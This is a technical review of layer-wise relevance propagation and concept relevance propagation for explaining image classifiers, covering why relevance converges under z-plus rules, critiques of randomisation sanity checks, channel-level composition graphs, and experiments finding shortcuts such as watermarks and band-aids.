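Sixt and colleagues tested composites of this kind and concluded that they only partly solve the problem. On VGG-16, randomising the upper weights mainly changed how strongly each region of the map was coloured, while the details within a region stayed much the same. The fully connected layers can move relevance to the zebra's positions, but the z-plus matrices in the layers below still make the relevance at each position converge. Composites can therefore score well on tests that use boxes and image grids without showing which details of the zebra mattered.

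Composites had less effect on ResNet-50. The network averages each channel over the whole image and then applies a single fully connected layer, which leaves few layers near the output where a composite could use a different rule. Its last convolutions work on channels of only 7×7 positions, so a few successive 3×3 filters are enough to mix information from the entire image.

Contrastive LRP doesn't change the convergence either, since it also passes its starting relevance through z-plus matrices. It removes what the two maps have in common and magnifies the difference. In the two-neuron example, the difference after five layers is (0.0003, −0.0003), which is correct but tiny. In a much longer chain, it could be smaller than the computer's rounding error.

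### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the outcome of a randomisation test depends on the images. They built tasks in which each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label. One network learned to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both gradients and guided backprop highlighted the correct object for each network, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. These results gave no reason to prefer gradients to guided backprop, although guided backprop had failed the original test.

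In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom had helped to invent LRP, made a broader case against using such tests to rank methods. When they replaced the highest-ranked patches of an image with blurred copies, guided backprop and several LRP variants outperformed gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Randomisation tests put the same methods in roughly the opposite order.

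One reason is that the similarity scores reward noise. SSIM includes the factor

(2 × σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are random noise, their covariance is about zero and the factor is close to its minimum for non-negative covariance. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would get a nearly perfect score. Gradient maps from deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so they have an advantage in this test. The same objection applies to the SSIM scores of 0.4 to 0.8 by which LRP-0 seemed to distinguish between classes. Some of that difference may be noise, and in an example from Kohlbrenner and colleagues, the LRP-0 maps for a dog and a cat in one photograph gave prominence to much the same areas.

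Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should change only partly when the top of a network is randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of smooth lake, nothing above them can, whatever its weights. Large activations are also likely to keep a large influence. Suppose some activations are at least K times as large as the rest, and the next layer has random weights. When the large group's combined contribution is positive, the probability that the small group matches or exceeds it is at most

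1/2 − (1/π) × arctan(K × √(number of large / number of small))

If K is 10 and the groups are the same size, this is about 3%. With nine small activations for every large one, it is about 9%.

They accept that a map should respond in some way when the weights change, so the test can still show whether a method depends on the weights at all. They object to using the test to rank the methods that respond.

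Most of the case against z-plus still holds despite this critique, because Sixt and colleagues kept the network's trained weights when they compared classes and when they passed random relevance backward. Deletion tests mostly use explanations of the main object in a photograph, so they provide little evidence about whether a method can separate two classes.

### The input alignment account

Guided backprop and z-plus both discard negative terms in the backward pass. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that this pulls the map toward the input image.

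In a hidden layer with many neurons whose weights point in random directions, the active neurons are those whose weights point roughly the same way as the input. An ordinary gradient adds up these weights with both positive and negative signs, so they largely cancel. Keeping only the positive terms gives a sum that points roughly toward the input. Zheng and colleagues proved that, for one hidden layer with enough such neurons, the map approaches the image. A second theorem shows that alignment in an upper layer improves alignment below it if the weights are at right angles to each other and equally long. Random weights come close to meeting this condition, but trained weights do not.

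On this account, the maps stay similar under random weights because random weights support alignment as well as trained ones do. In tests on VGG-16, Zheng and colleagues replaced the gradient rule with z-plus or guided backprop one layer at a time, starting from the top. The maps became steadily more similar to the input, and the effect was stronger with random weights than with trained ones.

Zheng and colleagues also tried to test their theory against its rivals by deleting weights instead of randomising them. They kept only 0.25% of the inputs in fully connected layers and only the first row and column of each convolutional filter. The maps lost much of their content, although randomising the same layers had changed them little. They take this as evidence against the rank-one explanation, which they say predicts no change in either case. That seems too strong, because the rank-one theorem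 excludes matrices whose columns are at right angles, and deleting nearly all the weights makes such columns much more common. Convolutions also converge position by position, so a deletion that leaves relevance at only a few positions should leave gaps in the map.

The two explanations are largely compatible. The theorem shows that z-plus maps for different classes approach a common map, and input alignment may explain why that map looks like the photograph. Zheng and colleagues conclude that such maps show which information the network uses, not how much each pixel contributed. If they are right, a hidden trace made with z-plus throughout would also mostly describe the image.

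### Batch normalisation and skip connections

Most networks later than VGG-16 use batch normalisation, skip connections or both. After training, batch normalisation only rescales and shifts the value of each neuron:

new value = s × (z_j − m) + t

where s, m and t are fixed numbers for each channel. The convolution before it can therefore absorb it, with weights of s × w_ij and a bias of s × (b_j − m) + t. The usual rules then apply to the combined layer. Gu and colleagues took a shortcut and passed relevance straight through normalisation layers and past the biases. For z-plus this gives the same result if s is positive, because s appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. If s is negative, it reverses the sign of every contribution, and the shortcut sends relevance to exactly the wrong inputs.

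A skip connection adds a layer's input to the output of later layers. The natural rule divides relevance between the two terms in proportion to their values. If a neuron's value is 4, with 3 from the skip connection and 1 from the convolutions, the skip connection receives three quarters of the relevance. Binder and colleagues used LRP to separate the two routes in ResNet-34 and then randomised one convolution in its last block. The relevance that came through the skip connection hardly changed, while the smaller share from the convolutions changed a lot. The class scores before and after randomisation were also strongly correlated, so the nearly unchanged heatmap was faithful in this case.

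Skip connections should also slow the collapse, since they copy relevance without mixing it. If half of the relevance in the two-neuron example skips each layer, the matrix has rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). After five layers, the first class has relevances of about 0.539 and 0.461, a much larger gap than without the skip. But the gap still shrinks with every layer, so it could become very small in a network as deep as ResNet-50.

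Two methods from 2025 address these architectures more generally. Relative LRP avoids dividing by small values everywhere except at skip connections, and conserves relevance only up to a constant factor. DynamicLRP applies its rules to individual operations, such as additions and multiplications, so a new type of layer doesn't need its own rule. Neither change alone stops a long product of non-negative matrices from converging.

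### Traces that stop at a hidden layer

A heatmap needs the whole backward pass, but a trace of hidden channels can stop after fewer matrices. In VGG-16, relevance reaches features.28 after the three fully connected layers, and each convolution below that adds one more matrix. The table applies the two-neuron example to these counts. The gap, which starts at 1, is the difference in one neuron's relevance between two classes. The last column assumes the composite's epsilon rule leaves the gap unchanged in the fully connected layers.

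| Trace stops at | Fully connected layers passed | Convolutions passed | Gap with z-plus throughout | Gap with a composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| features.28 | 3 | 0 | 0.008 | 1 |
| features.26 | 3 | 1 | 0.0016 | 0.2 |
| features.24 | 3 | 2 | 0.0003 | 0.04 |
| features.10 | 3 | 8 | 0.00000002 | 0.000003 |
| Pixels | 3 | 13 | less than 0.00000000001 | 0.0000000008 |

The factor of five per layer is invented, and real layers will differ, but the pattern carries over. With z-plus throughout, even a trace that stops at features.28 may have lost most of the difference between classes, because fully connected layers mix everything. With a composite, the difference reaches features.28 and then fades over the convolutions. Achtibat and colleagues found negative relevance for a keyboard channel, which shows that their trace didn't use z-plus in every layer, since that would have made every channel's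 relevance positive.

In the convolutional layers, a class's list of channels can depend on where its relevance lands, even if the relevances at each position have converged, so that the channels there always receive the same proportions. If the fully connected layers send the "zebra" relevance to the left of the photograph and the "elephant" relevance to the right, the two classes will have different lists because those regions contain different features. Two bird classes whose relevance falls on the same bird would get nearly the same list. A trace could then correctly associate stripes with the zebra but be unable to show which feathers favoured "bee eater" over another bird.

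The same reasoning applies to traces that start at a hidden unit. The first step down from a channel involves a single matrix, and two channels at the same position can have completely different columns in it, so their immediate parts can be distinct. After several more steps, the parts a trace finds become more alike whichever channel it started from. The first level of a composition graph is therefore more reliable evidence than the third or fourth.

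Two experiments on VGG-16 support this. Gu and colleagues chose eight active neurons in the first fully connected layer for a photograph of a toyshop and traced each one back to the pixels with LRP. The eight maps were almost identical. Contrastive maps differed for most of the neurons, linking one to a toy lion, another to a gorilla and another to a panda. Covering the patch marked most strongly in a neuron's contrastive map usually reduced that neuron's activation more than the others', so the neurons did respond to different parts of the image, even though their ordinary maps looked alike.

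Zheng and colleagues traced relevance back from different layers, comparing the largest 10% of activations with the smallest 10% above zero. The two sets gave clearly different maps when the traces started in lower layers, but the difference disappeared when they started in upper layers. Zheng and colleagues presented this as evidence against the view that large activations explain the stability of heatmaps, but one would also expect this result if relevance converges a little more with each layer.

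A researcher can check a trace by repeating it for a second class, or from a second channel, and comparing the relevances at the layer where the trace stops. If the relevances for two classes are nearly the same, the classes may depend on the same channels, or the backward pass may have lost the difference between them. The researcher can distinguish these cases by switching off the channels with the highest relevance and measuring both class scores.

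## 2022 to 2023: relevance for single channels and the links between them

Most early users of LRP discarded the shares of the class score that it gives to hidden neurons. Achtibat and colleagues say this was because nobody could interpret those neurons, so a list of their scores explained nothing. Their method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), keeps the shares and adds example images that help people name each channel. They released it in 2022 and published it in a journal in September 2023. Its backward pass implements the filtering by channel that Montavon and colleagues suggested in 2017.

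### Masking the backward pass

CRP has four steps:

1. Choose a class and run LRP from its score down to a hidden layer.
2. Add up the relevance at all positions of each channel, which gives one number per channel.
3. Set the relevance of every channel to zero, except for the channel or channels of interest.
4. Continue LRP from there to the pixels.

The number from step 2 is the channel's relevance. Step 4 produces a conditional heatmap, which shows where in the image the chosen channels' relevance came from.

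The only change to LRP is an extra factor in the message from a neuron j to a neuron i below it:

R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) × m_j × R_j

The mask m_j is 1 if neuron j belongs to a chosen channel and 0 otherwise. In layers without a condition, it is 1 for every neuron. Ordinary LRP already applies such a mask at the output, where it keeps one class score and sets the others to zero. The fraction can come from any of the propagation rules.

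A mask can also keep several channels of one layer, which produces the sum of their separate heatmaps. Masks in two layers keep only the relevance that passes through chosen channels in both. Achtibat and colleagues compare the first case to a logical OR and the second to a logical AND. The software applies all the masks during one backward pass, so a conditional heatmap takes about as long to compute as an ordinary one. Fraunhofer HHI's paper on *concept relevance propagation* also describes using the method on networks that locate or outline objects instead of classifying whole images.

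### Why the conditional heatmaps add up

The forward pass fixes the fractions z_ij / z_j, and masking doesn't change them. The relevance of a pixel is therefore a weighted sum of the relevances in the masked layer, with weights that stay the same whichever channels the mask keeps:

R_pixel = Σ over neurons j of (weight from j to the pixel) × R_j

Grouping the neurons by channel gives

ordinary heatmap = Σ over channels c of (heatmap conditional on c)

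Each conditional heatmap is thus an exact share of the ordinary one. Xiong and colleagues describe a pixel's ordinary relevance as the total relevance of all paths from that pixel to the class score, and its conditional relevance as the total for only the paths through the chosen channel. In VGG-16, every path crosses features.28 in exactly one channel, so the conditional heatmaps for that layer's channels count each path once and add up to the ordinary heatmap. In a network with skip connections, some paths bypass the layer, so its channels account for only part of the heatmap. Achtibat and colleagues found that most layers of ResNet-34, which has skip connections, received less than 7% of the total relevance.

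The worked graph shows the split. Its hidden neurons h1 and h2 have relevances of 3 and 2.

| Rule | Condition | a1 | a2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-plus | h1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| z-plus | h2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| z-plus | None | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| LRP-0 | h1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| LRP-0 | h2 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| LRP-0 | None | 5 | 0 | 5 |

With LRP-0, the ordinary heatmap gives a2 no relevance. The conditional heatmaps show that a2 supported the output through h1 and counted against it by the same amount through h2. With z-plus, conditioning on h2 gives (2, 0), which hides a2's effect through h2, even though setting a2 to zero would raise h2 from 1 to 2. The shares are exact under both rules, but they are shares of the heatmap the rule produces, which may be wrong.

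If the rules below the masked layer conserve relevance, the values in a conditional heatmap add up to the relevance of its channel, so channels can be compared even when their relevance covers areas of different sizes. In a photograph of a dog, Achtibat and colleagues found that a "fur" channel contributed more to the "dog" score than an "eye" channel did. The ordinary heatmap gave the opposite impression because the fur channel's relevance was spread thinly over the body, while the eye channel's fell on a few pixels where a "snout" channel added more.

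### Which channels matter where

Adding up a channel's conditional heatmap inside one region shows how much of the channel's relevance came from there. A concept atlas extends this to the whole image. The software divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and adds up every channel's conditional heatmap inside each patch. It then colours each patch according to the channel with the highest total and overlays dots in the colour of the runner-up.

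Achtibat and colleagues used a ResNet-34 trained to recognise bird species to make an atlas for a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker. Channels they named "red spot" and "black eyes" were the most relevant in the head, and two "dots" channels covered most of the upper body. The "red spot" channel also came second in the tail, which has a red stripe that is easy to overlook. An atlas shows only the most relevant channels in each patch, so a channel that ranks third everywhere would not appear, even if its total relevance were high. In another network, computing heatmaps for all 512 channels of one layer took 8 to 12 seconds on a single graphics card.

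Using photographs of animals, Gibaru and Nyiri recorded all the relevance values for features.28 in tables with a row for each channel and a column for each region. The top ten channels for the head and the top ten for the body were mostly different, with a median of three in common.

### The link between two channels

A channel's relevance doesn't show which lower channels supplied it. For that, Achtibat and colleagues go back to the individual messages. Let d be a channel and c a channel in the layer below. The neuron of d at position p sends this message to the neuron of c at position q:

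R_{(q,c)←(p,d)} = (z_{(q,c)(p,d)} / z_(p,d)) × R_(p,d)

Adding up the messages over the positions in both layers gives one number for the pair of channels:

edge from c to d = Σ over p, Σ over q of R_{(q,c)←(p,d)}

The relevance and value of the upper neuron don't depend on q, so they can move outside the inner sum:

edge from c to d = Σ over p of (R_(p,d) / z_(p,d)) × (Σ over q of z_{(q,c)(p,d)})

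The inner sum is the contribution of channel c to channel d at position p. The edge is therefore the weighted sum of these contributions over positions, where each position's weight is its relevance per unit of value.

For example, suppose an upper channel has a value of 4 and a relevance of 2 at a bird's head, and a value of 2 and no relevance at the branch. A lower channel contributes 3 to it at the head and 1 at the branch. The total contribution is 4, but the edge between the two channels is 3/4 × 2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1.5, because the branch had no effect on the score. If the rule conserves relevance, the edges from all the lower channels add up to the upper channel's relevance of 2, so this channel supplies 75% of it.

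*Neural Network Interpretability With Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bhati, Neha and colleagues, 2024) uses LRP to draw a graph of selected neurons in each layer of VGG-16 and highlights the longest paths through them. The selection scores each neuron separately, so the graph's edges, unlike those above, don't measure how much relevance passed from one neuron to another.

### Drawing a composition graph

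A composition graph starts from one channel and follows its strongest edges downward:

1. Run LRP from the class score to the layer of the starting channel, and mask all the other channels there.
2. Pass the remaining relevance down one layer, add it up for each channel and keep the top few.
3. For each channel kept, run a new backward pass with two masks, one for the starting channel and one for the kept channel, and rank the channels one layer further down.
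4. Repeat, adding a mask for each new layer.

Step 3 needs separate passes because a single pass would mix the relevance arriving from all the channels above. It could show that a "threads" channel mattered to the starting channel, but not which intermediate channel carried its effect. Keeping two channels at each step takes three passes for a graph two layers deep and fifteen for one four layers deep. Keeping only the top channels is a greedy search, so it can miss a strong path that begins with a weak edge.

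In the finished drawing, the width of each line shows its share of relevance, and each channel appears with example images and its own conditional heatmap. The heatmaps restore some of the spatial layout that is lost when the relevance for each line is summed over positions.

The bee-eater trace is a graph of this kind. It leads from channel 102 of features.28 ("animal on branch") down to channels for wood, feathers and threads. Achtibat and colleagues kept the top two channels at each step. They used the z-plus rule in the convolutions, so each edge in the first step is a lower channel's share of the positive contributions to channel 102, weighted by relevance at each position.

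The graph only partly explains what activated channel 102, because it leaves out the other 510 channels of features.26, which together may have contributed more than the two it shows. Switching off the feather channels would test whether channel 102 can stay active without them.

Two more graphs break down channels that respond to a mixture of features. Channel 19 of features.28, "animal in dry grassland", contributed to the score for "leopard". Its most important inputs were vegetation channels such as "bushy, strawy", and it also received input from a "dotted, spotted" channel. In the batch-normalized VGG-16, the researchers traced a channel for "lizard legs and heads" on a photograph of a green anole. The heatmaps for the lower channels feeding into it focused on either the head or the legs, so the graph separated parts that the upper channel combined.

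### Choosing images by relevance

The names in these graphs come from reference images. Instead of choosing the images that activate a channel most, Achtibat and colleagues proposed relevance maximisation, which ranks images by the channel's relevance:

activation score = Σ over positions p of (activation of the channel at p)

relevance score = Σ over positions p of (relevance of the channel at p, for a chosen class)

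The chosen class is usually the image's true label. The top eight or so images become the reference images. Either score can use the largest value in the channel instead of the sum.

The two rankings differ because a strong activation may have no effect on later layers. Suppose a channel with value x1 feeds only one neuron, which computes ReLU(x1 − x2). In one image, x1 is 10 and x2 is 12, so the neuron is off and the channel receives no relevance. In another, x1 is 4 and x2 is 1, so the neuron is on and the channel can receive relevance. The first image ranks higher by activation, but the second ranks higher by relevance if the neuron supports the class.

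Ranking classes by activation and by relevance can give very different results, as it does for channel 350 of features.26 in VGG-16. Of the ten classes that activated the channel most on average, eight were vehicles and the other two were bananas and artichokes. The three classes for which it had the most relevance were "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile". On the alligator image that ranked first by relevance, the channel held 5.1% of the layer's absolute relevance, the second-highest share of any channel. On the ambulance image that activated it most, it held 0.8% and ranked 27th.

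These figures come from the same relevance scores that selected the images, so they can't show that relevance made the better choice. A bird classifier provides some independent evidence. Two channels in its first layer, 38 and 55, responded most strongly to green, but the relevance-based images suggested that the network used channel 55 for yellow. The researchers could check this because first-layer weights apply directly to colours. They found that channel 55 suppresses blue, the opposite of yellow, while channel 38 suppresses red.

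Relevance-based selection also depended less than activation-based selection on whether the score used the sum or the maximum. For channel 323 of features.28, summed relevance, maximum relevance and summed activation all selected maritime scenes, but maximum activation mostly selected the legs of long-haired dogs. This stability makes the images easier to use, but it doesn't show that the method is correct.

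Relevance starts from the class score, so the ranking favours images that the network classifies confidently. To correct this bias, Achtibat and colleagues suggest dividing each relevance by the total absolute relevance in its layer. They also recommend looking at both sets of images.

### Different images for different classes

A channel's activation on an image is the same for every class, but its relevance depends on the class where the backward pass starts, so one channel can have a separate set of reference images for each class. For channel 457 of features.28, the three classes with the highest average relevance were "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen". The images showed red berries, red stripes and the red skin on a hen's head, which together suggest that the channel detects red. Someone who saw only one of these sets might have given the channel a much narrower name.

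Sorting the most activating images by label would also give a set for each class, but activation doesn't show whether a channel supports that class. A channel can be active on a photograph of a hen and count against "hen", or respond to something else in the picture.

Even well-chosen images can mislead if they show too much. Achtibat and colleagues admit that a red dot on a bird's head distracted them from the stripes on its breast, which the channel actually responded to. They therefore crop each reference image to the receptive field of the most active or relevant neuron. To get a heatmap of where the channel responds, they run a backward pass from the channel's own activation, then black out pixels with less than 40% of the highest relevance. A heatmap that starts from a class score instead shows where the network uses the channel for that class.

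### What the traces assume

CRP normally treats each channel as one concept. Achtibat and colleagues call this a simplification, since several channels may share a concept and one channel may respond to several unrelated things. The method also accepts groups of channels, but someone has to choose the groups. Later researchers looked for better units than single channels, but the simplification remains common. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies CRP to a network that processes genetic sequences and treats every filter as one concept.

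People choose the names for channels, and their choices don't change the numbers in the trace. Some channels are hard to name. When VGG-16 classified a photograph of a koala, four of the five most relevant channels in features.26 had heatmaps on the animal's face, but it wasn't clear from the reference images what those channels detected there. For their user study, the researchers started with suggestions from MILAN, an automatic captioning program, and edited them where necessary.

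The composite affects every edge in the composition graph. Achtibat and colleagues used the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers, z-plus in the convolutions and the flat rule in the first convolution. Since z-plus ignores negative contributions, the graph of a channel with positive relevance at every position can't include a lower channel that reduced its activation. They suggest sorting the lower channels by ascending relevance to find the ones that contradict a concept, but with z-plus this would mostly return channels with no relevance.

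Other rules would give different graphs, as they did for h2 in the worked graph. Gibaru and Nyiri found that their tables of channels and regions also differed between two rules on real photographs. Xiong and colleagues also point out that CRP specifies how to pass relevance but does not guarantee that scores from different layers are comparable. For example, if a rule loses relevance on the way down, a lower channel can have a smaller score than an upper one even if both supplied the same fraction of their layer's total.

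## 2022 to 2026: what channel traces showed in trained networks

Achtibat and colleagues applied CRP to networks that classify birds, everyday objects and skin lesions. They based some of their findings on inspecting relevance scores, heatmaps and reference images, and others on intervening inside the network.

| Case | Network and layer | Images | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern flicker | ResNet-34, layer3.0.conv2 | 1 | Inspection |
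| Buttons | VGG-16 with batch normalization, features.40 | 1 per class | Inspection |
| Ranking of channels | VGG-16, features.0, features.14 and features.28 | 250 | Intervention |
| Watermark on a safe | VGG-16 with batch normalization, features.30 | 1 | Intervention for "safe", inspection for other classes |
| Swimming trunks | VGG-16, features.28 | 1 | Intervention |
| Band-aids | VGG-16 for skin lesions, features.28 | 160 and 25 | Intervention on a region of the layer |

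### The channels behind a bird's head

The ordinary heatmap for the northern flicker is strongest on the bird's head, especially the black eye and the red stripe. It doesn't show whether their colour or their shape mattered, or how much the feathers contributed. Comparing it with heatmaps for other species helps little, since those almost always mark the head or upper body too.

The concept atlas for this photograph came from layer3.0.conv2 of a ResNet-34 that correctly identified 76% of test photographs of birds. The "red spot" and "black eyes" channels had their relevance on the head, two "dots" channels had theirs on the torso, and a fifth channel, "elongated dots and stripes", had its relevance on the wings. The dotted texture was the most relevant feature, although someone looking at the heatmap would probably have named the head.

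The channels were hard to name at first because their reference images came from the bird dataset and often showed whole birds of one species, which share many features. When the researchers added ImageNet photographs, the images for one "dots" channel shared only dots about three pixels wide, and those for the "red spot" channel shared only red spots.

The five channels can't account for the whole score, because some relevance bypasses the layer through skip connections. On average, layer3.0.conv2 received about 52% of the relevance in a ResNet-34. The researchers also didn't switch off the "dots" channels or edit the spots out of the photograph, so the claim that the network relied on them is based on inspection.

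### Similar channels with opposite relevance

The button channels belong to the last convolution of the batch-normalized VGG-16. Achtibat and colleagues found them by comparing activations. For two channels q and p, they listed the activations at every position as vectors A_q and A_p and computed

similarity = average over the reference images of q of (A_q · A_p) / (length of A_q × length of A_p)

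They then averaged this with the same quantity for the reference images of p. The result is 1 if the two channels are always active in the same places and proportions, and 0 if their activations never overlap. On a single image with three positions, activations of (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) have a similarity of 4/5.

One cluster of similar channels included 7, 94, 357 and 446. Their reference images showed typewriter keys, laptop keyboards, telephone buttons, dials and roof shingles. The round-button and keyboard channels had relevance of opposite signs for "remote control" and "laptop", which suggests that the channels should not be merged into one "button" unit, even though someone could reasonably do so based on activation alone.

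These signs are more reliable than most relevance scores. Only a pooling step and the fully connected layers come after features.40, and the researchers used the epsilon rule there, so relevance at features.40 is close to gradient times activation. A negative value therefore means that a slightly higher activation would lower the class score. Setting a whole channel to zero is a much larger change and could have a different effect. The researchers didn't test this, so this case also relies on inspection.

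Another cluster in the same layer contains four channels for the legs of dogs and other animals. From the reference images, the researchers associated channels 139 and 328 with long fur and channels 282 and 359 with short fur. Yet the relevance scores for a photograph of a brown, long-haired dog indicated that the network relied strongly on channels 282 and 359. Either the names or the relevance scores are wrong, and we can't tell which by inspection.

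### Switching off the most relevant channels

Achtibat and colleagues tested the relevance ranking by adapting pixel flipping to channels. They set a layer's channels to zero one after another, in order of relevance, and recorded the network's confidence in its original answer. They did this for 250 ImageNet photographs that VGG-16 had classified with a probability above 50%.

In features.28, zeroing the 14 most relevant of the 512 channels lowered confidence by 85% on average, and zeroing 20 lowered it by 95%. When channels were zeroed from least to most relevant, confidence stayed high until very few were left. This is good evidence that the ranking identifies the channels the network's confidence depends on. But the experiment didn't compare this ranking with one based on activation, so it doesn't show how much relevance improves on picking the most active channels.

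The sizes of the relevance scores match the effects of zeroing channels less well. The top 58 channels were needed to account for 85% of the positive relevance, but zeroing 14 was enough to remove 85% of the network's confidence. A channel with 5% of the relevance therefore doesn't necessarily supply 5% of the confidence.

A similar test on ResNet-34 supports the relevance scores of whole layers. Zeroing every channel of layer3.4.conv1, which received about 0.6% of the relevance, left average confidence above 80%. Zeroing channels in layer3.0.conv2, the layer used for the flicker, had a much stronger effect.

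### The watermark on the safe

For one ImageNet photograph of a safe, the heatmap marked a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a watermark. Achtibat and colleagues added up the relevance in that region for each channel of the layer features.30. The top channels included 203, 361, 454 and 483. The images that activated these channels most showed various white strokes, which did not suggest watermarks. The images in which these channels had the highest relevance mostly showed white lettering.

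They then set the 20 channels most relevant to the region to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in the four most probable classes. The channels helped the network recognise the safe but were not decisive for the correct classification. The researchers concluded that the network also relied on legitimate features and would work properly on safes without watermarks.

That conclusion is plausible but goes beyond the experiment, which used one photograph. The layer has 512 channels, and some of the other 492 may also have carried information about the watermark. Painting over the watermark in the photograph would remove that information from every channel.

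The researchers next looked for other classes that use channel 361. They found similar watermarks on photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers, and the channel's relevance fell on the lettering. The watermarks are visible in the photographs, but faint enough that people checking the dataset could easily have missed them. It is less certain that the network uses them for these classes, because the researchers reported no ablation for any class except "safe". The watermark's presence on several classes may also explain why it wasn't decisive, since it could narrow the choice to those classes but not distinguish a safe from a whistle.

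Channel 361 also had high relevance for the whiskers of a puma and the threads of a spider's web. Deleting it to remove the watermark's influence could make the network worse at recognising pumas and webs, so the researchers suggested correcting the problem only for the affected classes.

### Swimming trunks and band-aids

For a photograph of a man in swimming trunks standing in water, the five most relevant channels in layer features.28 responded to the upper body, skin, hair and water, but none focused on the trunks. Achtibat and colleagues set the channels with the most relevance on the man's skin to zero. The network's confidence in "swimming trunks" fell quickly, which they took as confirmation that it relied on a shortcut.

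The drop confirms that these channels mattered on this photograph, but it is weak evidence of what they detect. In the experiment with 250 photographs, zeroing the top channels of the same layer destroyed the network's confidence whatever the photographs showed. The claim that these channels detect bare skin still depends on their reference images.

The band-aid experiment tested the feature more directly. Many photographs in a collection of skin lesions contain colourful band-aids, and a VGG-16 trained on them had a channel in features.28, number 248, that responded to these. The researchers took the activations in the region of a band-aid and blended them into the same region for photographs without one:

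new activation = old activation + α × (band-aid activation − old activation)

Raising α from 0 to 1, with the rest of the layer unchanged, increased the score for benign moles more than that of any other class across 160 photographs. In 25 photographs that did contain a band-aid, blending in the average activations of plain skin instead lowered the score for benign moles. Both changes could alter the diagnosis.

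These results show that the network uses band-aids, and are the study's best evidence about a named feature. They don't show that channel 248 is responsible, because the blending replaced all 512 channels in the region. Channel 248's relevance rose as the band-aid appeared, but so did its activation, which relevance partly depends on.

### The user study

The study with the black border tested whether these explanations help people. Achtibat and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of VGG-16. In the first network's training data, the border appeared only on images from 30 of the classes, so the network could use it as a clue. The second network was trained with the border on every image, which made it useless as a clue. To check that the training had worked, the researchers cropped the border out of the images used in the study. This lowered the class score by 31.2% on average in the first network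 and by 0.3% in the second.

The researchers recruited 125 people online, most of them probably with no background in AI, and assigned 25 to each of five explanation methods. Each person saw explanations for 14 images, seven from each network, and judged whether the border had influenced the prediction. The SHAP method in the table hides parts of the image in many combinations and measures how the output changes.

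| Method | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with reference images | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

CRP was more accurate than every other method, by a statistically significant margin. People using it recognised the border's influence 89.1% of the time and correctly ruled it out 72.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% and 52.6% for Grad-CAM, the next best. People may have rated CRP the least clear because it gave them much more to look at.

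Part of CRP's advantage may come from the suggested channel names. The CRP group saw the four most relevant channels of features.28, each with a heatmap, example images and a suggested name. The other groups saw one heatmap and no text. The researchers, who knew about the border, had edited some of the names. Another group with the same images but no names would have shown how much the names contributed.

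Participants could also give a wrong answer by reading a heatmap correctly, because heatmaps sometimes put a lot of relevance on the border even for the network that ignored it. SHAP was at a disadvantage because it hid the image patch by patch, and the border ran through so many patches that hiding a few left most of it visible.

A border is a good test of whether an explanation reveals that a network relies on a particular feature, because the right answer is known for every image. But the participants knew what to look for, so the study didn't test whether people would discover a feature nobody had told them about. The border also occupies its own part of the image, so an accurate heatmap could in principle reveal it without any channels. Channels should help most when several features share one place, like the colour and shape of the flicker's eye. The study included no such case, and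 it didn't test composition graphs.

### Removing shortcuts from a network

Finding a shortcut such as the watermark is usually the first step toward removing it. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five correction methods on image classifiers trained on few images with very strong shortcuts. Some methods use explanations of the network, while others only rebalance the data or give more weight to the groups of images where the network does worst.

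Most of these methods require labels marking which images contain the shortcut. In practice nobody has these labels, so Delzer and Bender also generated them with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters the LRP heatmaps of many images. Images that the network classifies by the same strategy should end up in the same cluster. For the "safe" class, one cluster might have relevance on the watermark and another on the door.

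Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent one adds edited images to the training data to break the link between the shortcut and the class. SpRAy, however, worked less well when the features were complex or when very few images lacked the shortcut. The scarcity of such images also made it hard to tell which settings of a method worked best.

The researchers intervened on the networks by retraining or modifying them, then measured their accuracy. They studied clusters of heatmaps and didn't test CRP's channels. But their results suggest that finding a shortcut in one photograph, as in the watermark case, is much easier than finding every image it affects.

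### Testing channels statistically

A channel can have high relevance on a few images by chance. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* addresses this with statistical tests on a network that reads DNA. The network has five convolutional layers and predicts how accessible a stretch of 512 DNA letters is in 12 cell types of the zebrafish embryo. Accessibility indicates how active the stretch is. The researchers ran CRP on 18,000 stretches from chromosomes not used to fit the network's weights.

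For each channel, they asked whether its relevance carries information about differences between cell types that the rest of the layer doesn't already provide. They predicted both the measured accessibility and the channel's relevance from the relevance of the other channels, and multiplied what was left over:

product = (accessibility − predicted accessibility) × (relevance − predicted relevance)

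If the channel adds nothing, this product should average about zero.

Two channels that detect the same thing would each seem to add nothing, because each can be predicted from the other. The method therefore arranges the channels in a tree of clusters, with similar channels close together. It tests the whole layer first and moves down to smaller clusters only when the larger one passes. A cluster passes if

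p-value × (channels in the layer / channels in the cluster) ≤ α

where α is the accepted risk of any false finding. In a layer of 32 channels with α = 0.05, the whole layer needs a p-value of at most 0.05, a cluster of eight needs 0.0125, and a single channel needs about 0.0016.

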